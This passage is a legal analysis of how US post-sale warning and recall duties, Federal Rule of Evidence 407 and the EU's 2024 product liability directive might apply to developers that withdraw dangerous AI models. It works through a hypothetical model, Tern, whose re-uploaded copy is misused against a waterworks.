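State courts make most of this law. Many of them draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary that they are free to adopt or reject. Under its section 10, a seller is liable for harm if it fails to give a warning after the sale that a reasonable seller would have given. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out four conditions:

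- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the effort of warning them.

In that case, a man fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack and was badly hurt. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its warning on the dashboard, where it was no use to someone riding on the back. Three years before the accident, a lawyer had written to Textron about a similar death and asked for a warning on the back. The judge predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise a duty to warn after a sale, cited 16 decisions from elsewhere that had recognised one, and let the claim go ahead. According to Bexis, however, Illinois and Mississippi recognise no such duty.

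The developer of a hosted model can email its customers, but it usually doesn't know who has downloaded open weights. Warning people who misuse the model would be pointless, since they already know what they are doing. In the Tern example, the useful warning would go to the waterworks that run the flawed pump software. The waterworks never bought anything from the developer, but the man on the golf car wasn't a buyer either, and the four conditions don't mention buyers.

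*Post-Sale Duties*, a guide from the insurer Medmarc, notes that a company can meet its duties after a sale, such as the duty to warn, and still be liable for selling a product that was defective from the start.

The duty to recall is narrower. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered a recall or the seller volunteered to carry one out. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to act as a reasonable person would in recalling the product. The Restatement's commentary explains that manufacturers would face incalculable costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older versions. Courts in Kentucky and Kansas have added that government agencies are better able to weigh the costs and benefits of a recall. That argument holds only if an agency has suitable powers, but in June 2026 American officials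 had to use export controls to stop Fable 5.

In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, a victim can sue a company for negligently failing to recall or repair a product, according to a standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025). Bexis's claim that no one can sue a company for failing to recall a product sooner is therefore too sweeping for that state. The victim has to prove, among other things, that the company learned of the danger after the sale, that a reasonable company would have recalled or repaired the product, and that the failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

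Bexis relies on a 1993 California Supreme Court decision about an over-the-counter medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration had already considered the medicine's risk and judged warnings adequate while studies continued. The jury instruction rests mainly on cases about industrial equipment, where no regulator had made such a decision. An AI model withdrawn without any agency's involvement looks more like the equipment cases. In one of them, the manufacturer had warned owners of the danger and offered to fix it for $500, and the court held that a jury could still find the manufacturer negligent. A developer that offered a safer model only to customers who paid for an upgrade might face the same criticism.

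Section 11 concerns products a company has already supplied, so it doesn't protect a developer that keeps supplying a dangerous model. Giving a new customer access to a hosted model is a new supply, and arguably so is each new answer. A court would probably judge each supply by what the developer knew at the time.

### Promising a recall and carrying it out badly

Suppose Tern's developer announces that it is recalling the model and will get every public copy removed. The developer writes to one sharing site, gets no reply and does nothing more. It took on a duty it might not otherwise have had when it volunteered for a recall, and a jury could find that a reasonable company would have followed up. If the developer had only deleted its own download page, a victim would find it harder to argue that it had started a recall.

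Wilson Elser's *Is There Anything Good About the Good Samaritan Rule* (2014), an article from another defence law firm, describes a broader rule with a similar effect. Someone who takes on a service needed to protect others can be liable for doing it without reasonable care, if further conditions are met. Injured people use the rule to argue that a company's voluntary safety work created a duty and that the company then did too little.

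Failing to recall a product and recalling it carelessly are separate claims that require different proof. Injured people accused Respironics of both in litigation over its breathing machines, and the company itself wanted the court to analyse the accusations separately, according to a January 2024 opinion from the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. A company might defeat the claim that it should have recalled a product earlier by showing that it had no duty to do so, but that defence doesn't help against a claim that it carried out a recall carelessly.

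These rules can discourage limited efforts by making it look safer to do nothing. But the standard is reasonable care, and no developer could retrieve every copy of a published model. Tern's developer could instead promise to notify the main sharing sites and search them for new copies every week for six months. If it kept that promise, it would have a good defence even if many copies survived.

### Whether a jury hears about the withdrawal

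Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits when a victim's lawyer can tell the jury that a developer withdrew a model because it knew the model was dangerous. If the withdrawal would have made an earlier injury less likely, the lawyer can't use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* lets a judge admit the withdrawal for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's truthfulness or showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. For example, if a developer told the court it had no practical way to shut down its API, the judge could admit evidence that it had done so.

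The rule protects only measures that come after the injury. The official note to a 1997 amendment, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, explains that it doesn't exclude measures from before the event that caused the harm. Minnesota adopted the same limit for its own courts, according to a 2006 committee comment published by the Minnesota Legislature. Here is how it would apply to Tern if the developer learned of the danger in mid-April and closed the API on 1 May:

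| Date of the harm | Main complaint | Does Rule 407 keep out the withdrawal as proof of fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | The developer released an unsafe model | Yes |
| 25 April | The developer kept supplying a model it knew to be dangerous | Yes |
| 1 June, from a copy | The developer published the weights or did too little about copies | No |

The rule therefore gives the least protection in cases that arise only when a withdrawal leaks. A judge could still exclude the evidence for another reason, and it may not prove much if admitted. A withdrawal on 1 May shows what the developer believed by then, but a victim suing over the publication of the weights in March needs to show what the developer knew, or should have known, when it published them.

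The rule's limits are also less clear in practice than on paper. Textron added warnings to the backs of its golf cars in 2008, two years after the accident, and the New Hampshire judge mentioned them as a sign that a reasonable seller could have thought a warning was necessary. The judge did not discuss Rule 407 in the order and decided only that the claim could go forward, so the order doesn't show that a jury would have heard about the 2008 warnings.

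In Texas, if a manufacturer notifies a purchaser in writing of a defect in its product, a victim can use the notice to prove the defect (*Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*). This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to recommend a vague announcement, although operators and the public need a specific one to understand the danger. The developer could reduce this conflict by sending the details to likely victims instead of to customers, since the rule covers only notices to purchasers, but customers might then learn too little.

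### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. American courts would have to decide whether software is a product. The directive also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

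The Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for putting it into national law. Rules from 1985 cover earlier products, so they would apply to Fable 5 as Anthropic released it in June 2026. But if a developer substantially modifies an old model through an update after 9 December 2026, the modified version counts as newly released.

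Many of the harms people fear from AI fall outside the Directive, or only partly within it, because it compensates only individuals and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A resident falls ill after an attack on a waterworks | Yes, for the illness |
| The attack damages the waterworks' pumps | No, because the property is used only for business |
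| A criminal tricks someone into sending money | Not for a purely financial loss |
| Someone publishes a fake sexual image of a real person | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |
| An attack wipes the files on a family's computer | Yes, for the cost of recovering them |

Where a claim is possible, the victim still has to prove that the model was defective and caused the damage. The Directive leaves other national laws in place, so a fraud victim or a waterworks might be able to sue for negligence instead.

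The Directive may not cover models released with open weights, because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on a public repository doesn't by itself bring it within the rules. A university that shares a model for research is probably exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service probably isn't, because supply in the course of business counts even when it is free. The exclusion may also depend on the licence. The Directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute, but Mistral's licence for Large 4 restricts companies that want to sell access to the model, so the model may not qualify.

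### Control after release and the effect of a recall

Manufacturers can usually escape liability under the Directive by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the product is still within their control and the defect comes from their software, a missing safety update, or a substantial modification. A product counts as within a manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates for it. A provider of a hosted model therefore remains responsible for it while the service runs.

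A downloaded model is harder to classify. The developer can publish a safer version, which might count as an ability to supply updates, but it can't install that version on anyone's computer, and a misuser who prefers the old version won't install the new one. Under the Directive, manufacturers should not be liable for a missing security update when installing it is beyond their control.

A volunteer may also have stripped the safeguards from the copy. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer, but a volunteer who gives the altered file away does not. The victim could then seek compensation from the original developer. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" its modification, and the victim could argue that a licence letting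 anyone alter the weights does that. The developer could reply that general permission to modify a model isn't consent to removing its safeguards, and the wording supports either reading.

Unless other safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A careful developer will have foreseen that people would strip the safeguards, which could make it harder for the developer to pass responsibility to a company that strips them and sells the result.

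When a European court decides whether a product was defective, it must take into account any recall or other safety intervention by the company or an authority, but a recall doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. The court can consider a withdrawal even if it came after the harm, whereas the American rule keeps some withdrawals from the jury. The European court must also consider the reason for the withdrawal. Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 because a test had been missed would be weak evidence of a defect, especially as the model later did well on a similar test.

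A withdrawal also does not shorten the period in which people can sue. A victim normally has three years from learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with a limit of ten years after the product reached the market. A developer that withdraws a model after one month could still face claims over it nine years later. It should therefore keep its test results and records of misuse, because a court must presume a defect if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence in its possession.

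### A re-uploaded copy of Tern

Suppose Tern's developer closes the API on 15 April. A month later, a man finds a re-uploaded copy of the model and uses it to write a program that attacks a waterworks. The attack makes a resident ill, and she sues the developer. Her case depends partly on whether the developer published the weights or a thief stole them.

If the developer published the weights, she can argue that the developer chose to distribute the file the man used. Under American law, she would probably argue that publishing it was negligent, or that the developer should have warned the waterworks in April. A claim for failing to recall the copies would be weak in most states unless the developer had promised to recall them. Under the Directive, she would have to show that Tern lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts judge this partly by how a product can reasonably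 be expected to be used, which can include some misuse. The Directive's examples of such misuse are a distracted machine operator and a child. A deliberate attack on a waterworks is very different from either, and this may be the hardest part of her case.

If a thief took the weights, sections 10 and 11 are a poor fit, because the developer never sold or distributed the file. She would more naturally argue that the developer had guarded the weights carelessly. Her case would be stronger if the theft happened after 15 April, because by then the developer knew the model was dangerous and could have destroyed the weights or moved them somewhere safer. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it didn't place the product on the market, and the Directive's introduction mentions products that leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. She could answer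 that Tern was already on the market through the API. The developer would say it had sold access to a guarded service, not the file.

Whichever argument she uses, she has to show that the mistake she complains about led to her illness.

| Alleged mistake | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The man would have needed another model |
| Ending access too late | Little would have changed, because copies were public within days of release |
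| Doing too little about re-uploads | He might have searched longer or given up |
| Guarding the weights badly | He would have needed another model, if better security had stopped the thief |
| Failing to warn the waterworks | The operator might have repaired the pumps in time |

The timing of the withdrawal is therefore the weakest basis for her claim, although it is the decision the public is most likely to have heard about. Failure to warn is a better basis in one respect. The developer can't answer it by pointing to other models, because a pump repaired after a warning would have resisted the same attack whichever model was used.

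### The defence that a substitute would have served as well

If she complains about publication or theft, the developer can reply that the man would have used another model and made her just as ill. The three-group example gives a way to estimate how often that would be true. If the copy is as useful as the hosted model was, the share of a group's harm that would not have happened without it is:

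**1 − [d·s + (1−d)·b] ÷ h**

In these invented figures, the probability that the model caused a given victim's harm is 76% for casual users, 30% for skilled criminals and 5% for state teams. American civil courts usually require claimants to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so victims of casual users would meet that standard and victims of skilled criminals would not. If every victim sued and had no other evidence, the developer would pay for all 10 units of harm by casual users, although the model caused only 7.6 of them. It would pay for none of the criminals' 10 units, although the model caused 3.

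A court would want evidence about the man. The defence would be weak if he had tried two other models and failed, but strong if he already had an equally capable rival model on his laptop. The developer would also have to argue that its model was no better than free alternatives, and the resident's lawyer could read the jury the announcement in which the developer said it was better. Tests like Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7 could support the defence, but only if they covered the kind of help the man actually used.

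Some courts may give the defence little weight. In California, the resident could argue that Tern was a substantial factor because the man used it and no other model contributed. Parfit similarly holds that a gunman doesn't become innocent just because someone else would have fired. Under the Directive, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by arguing that the man's act also contributed to the damage, but this rule doesn't cover a substitute that nobody used. If technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, a European court must presume it once the resident shows that it is likely. The developer could then use evidence about substitutes to rebut the presumption.

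Her claim against Tern's developer would be weaker still if the man had used the rival's distilled model. The rival trained and supplied that model, so under the Directive the rival is the manufacturer. Tern contributed only answers, and the Directive doesn't count information as a product. If the rival is outside the EU, she can claim against its importer or authorised representative, but a model that people download free from a sharing site may have neither. Member states may compensate victims who can't find anyone to hold liable, but the Directive doesn't require them to.
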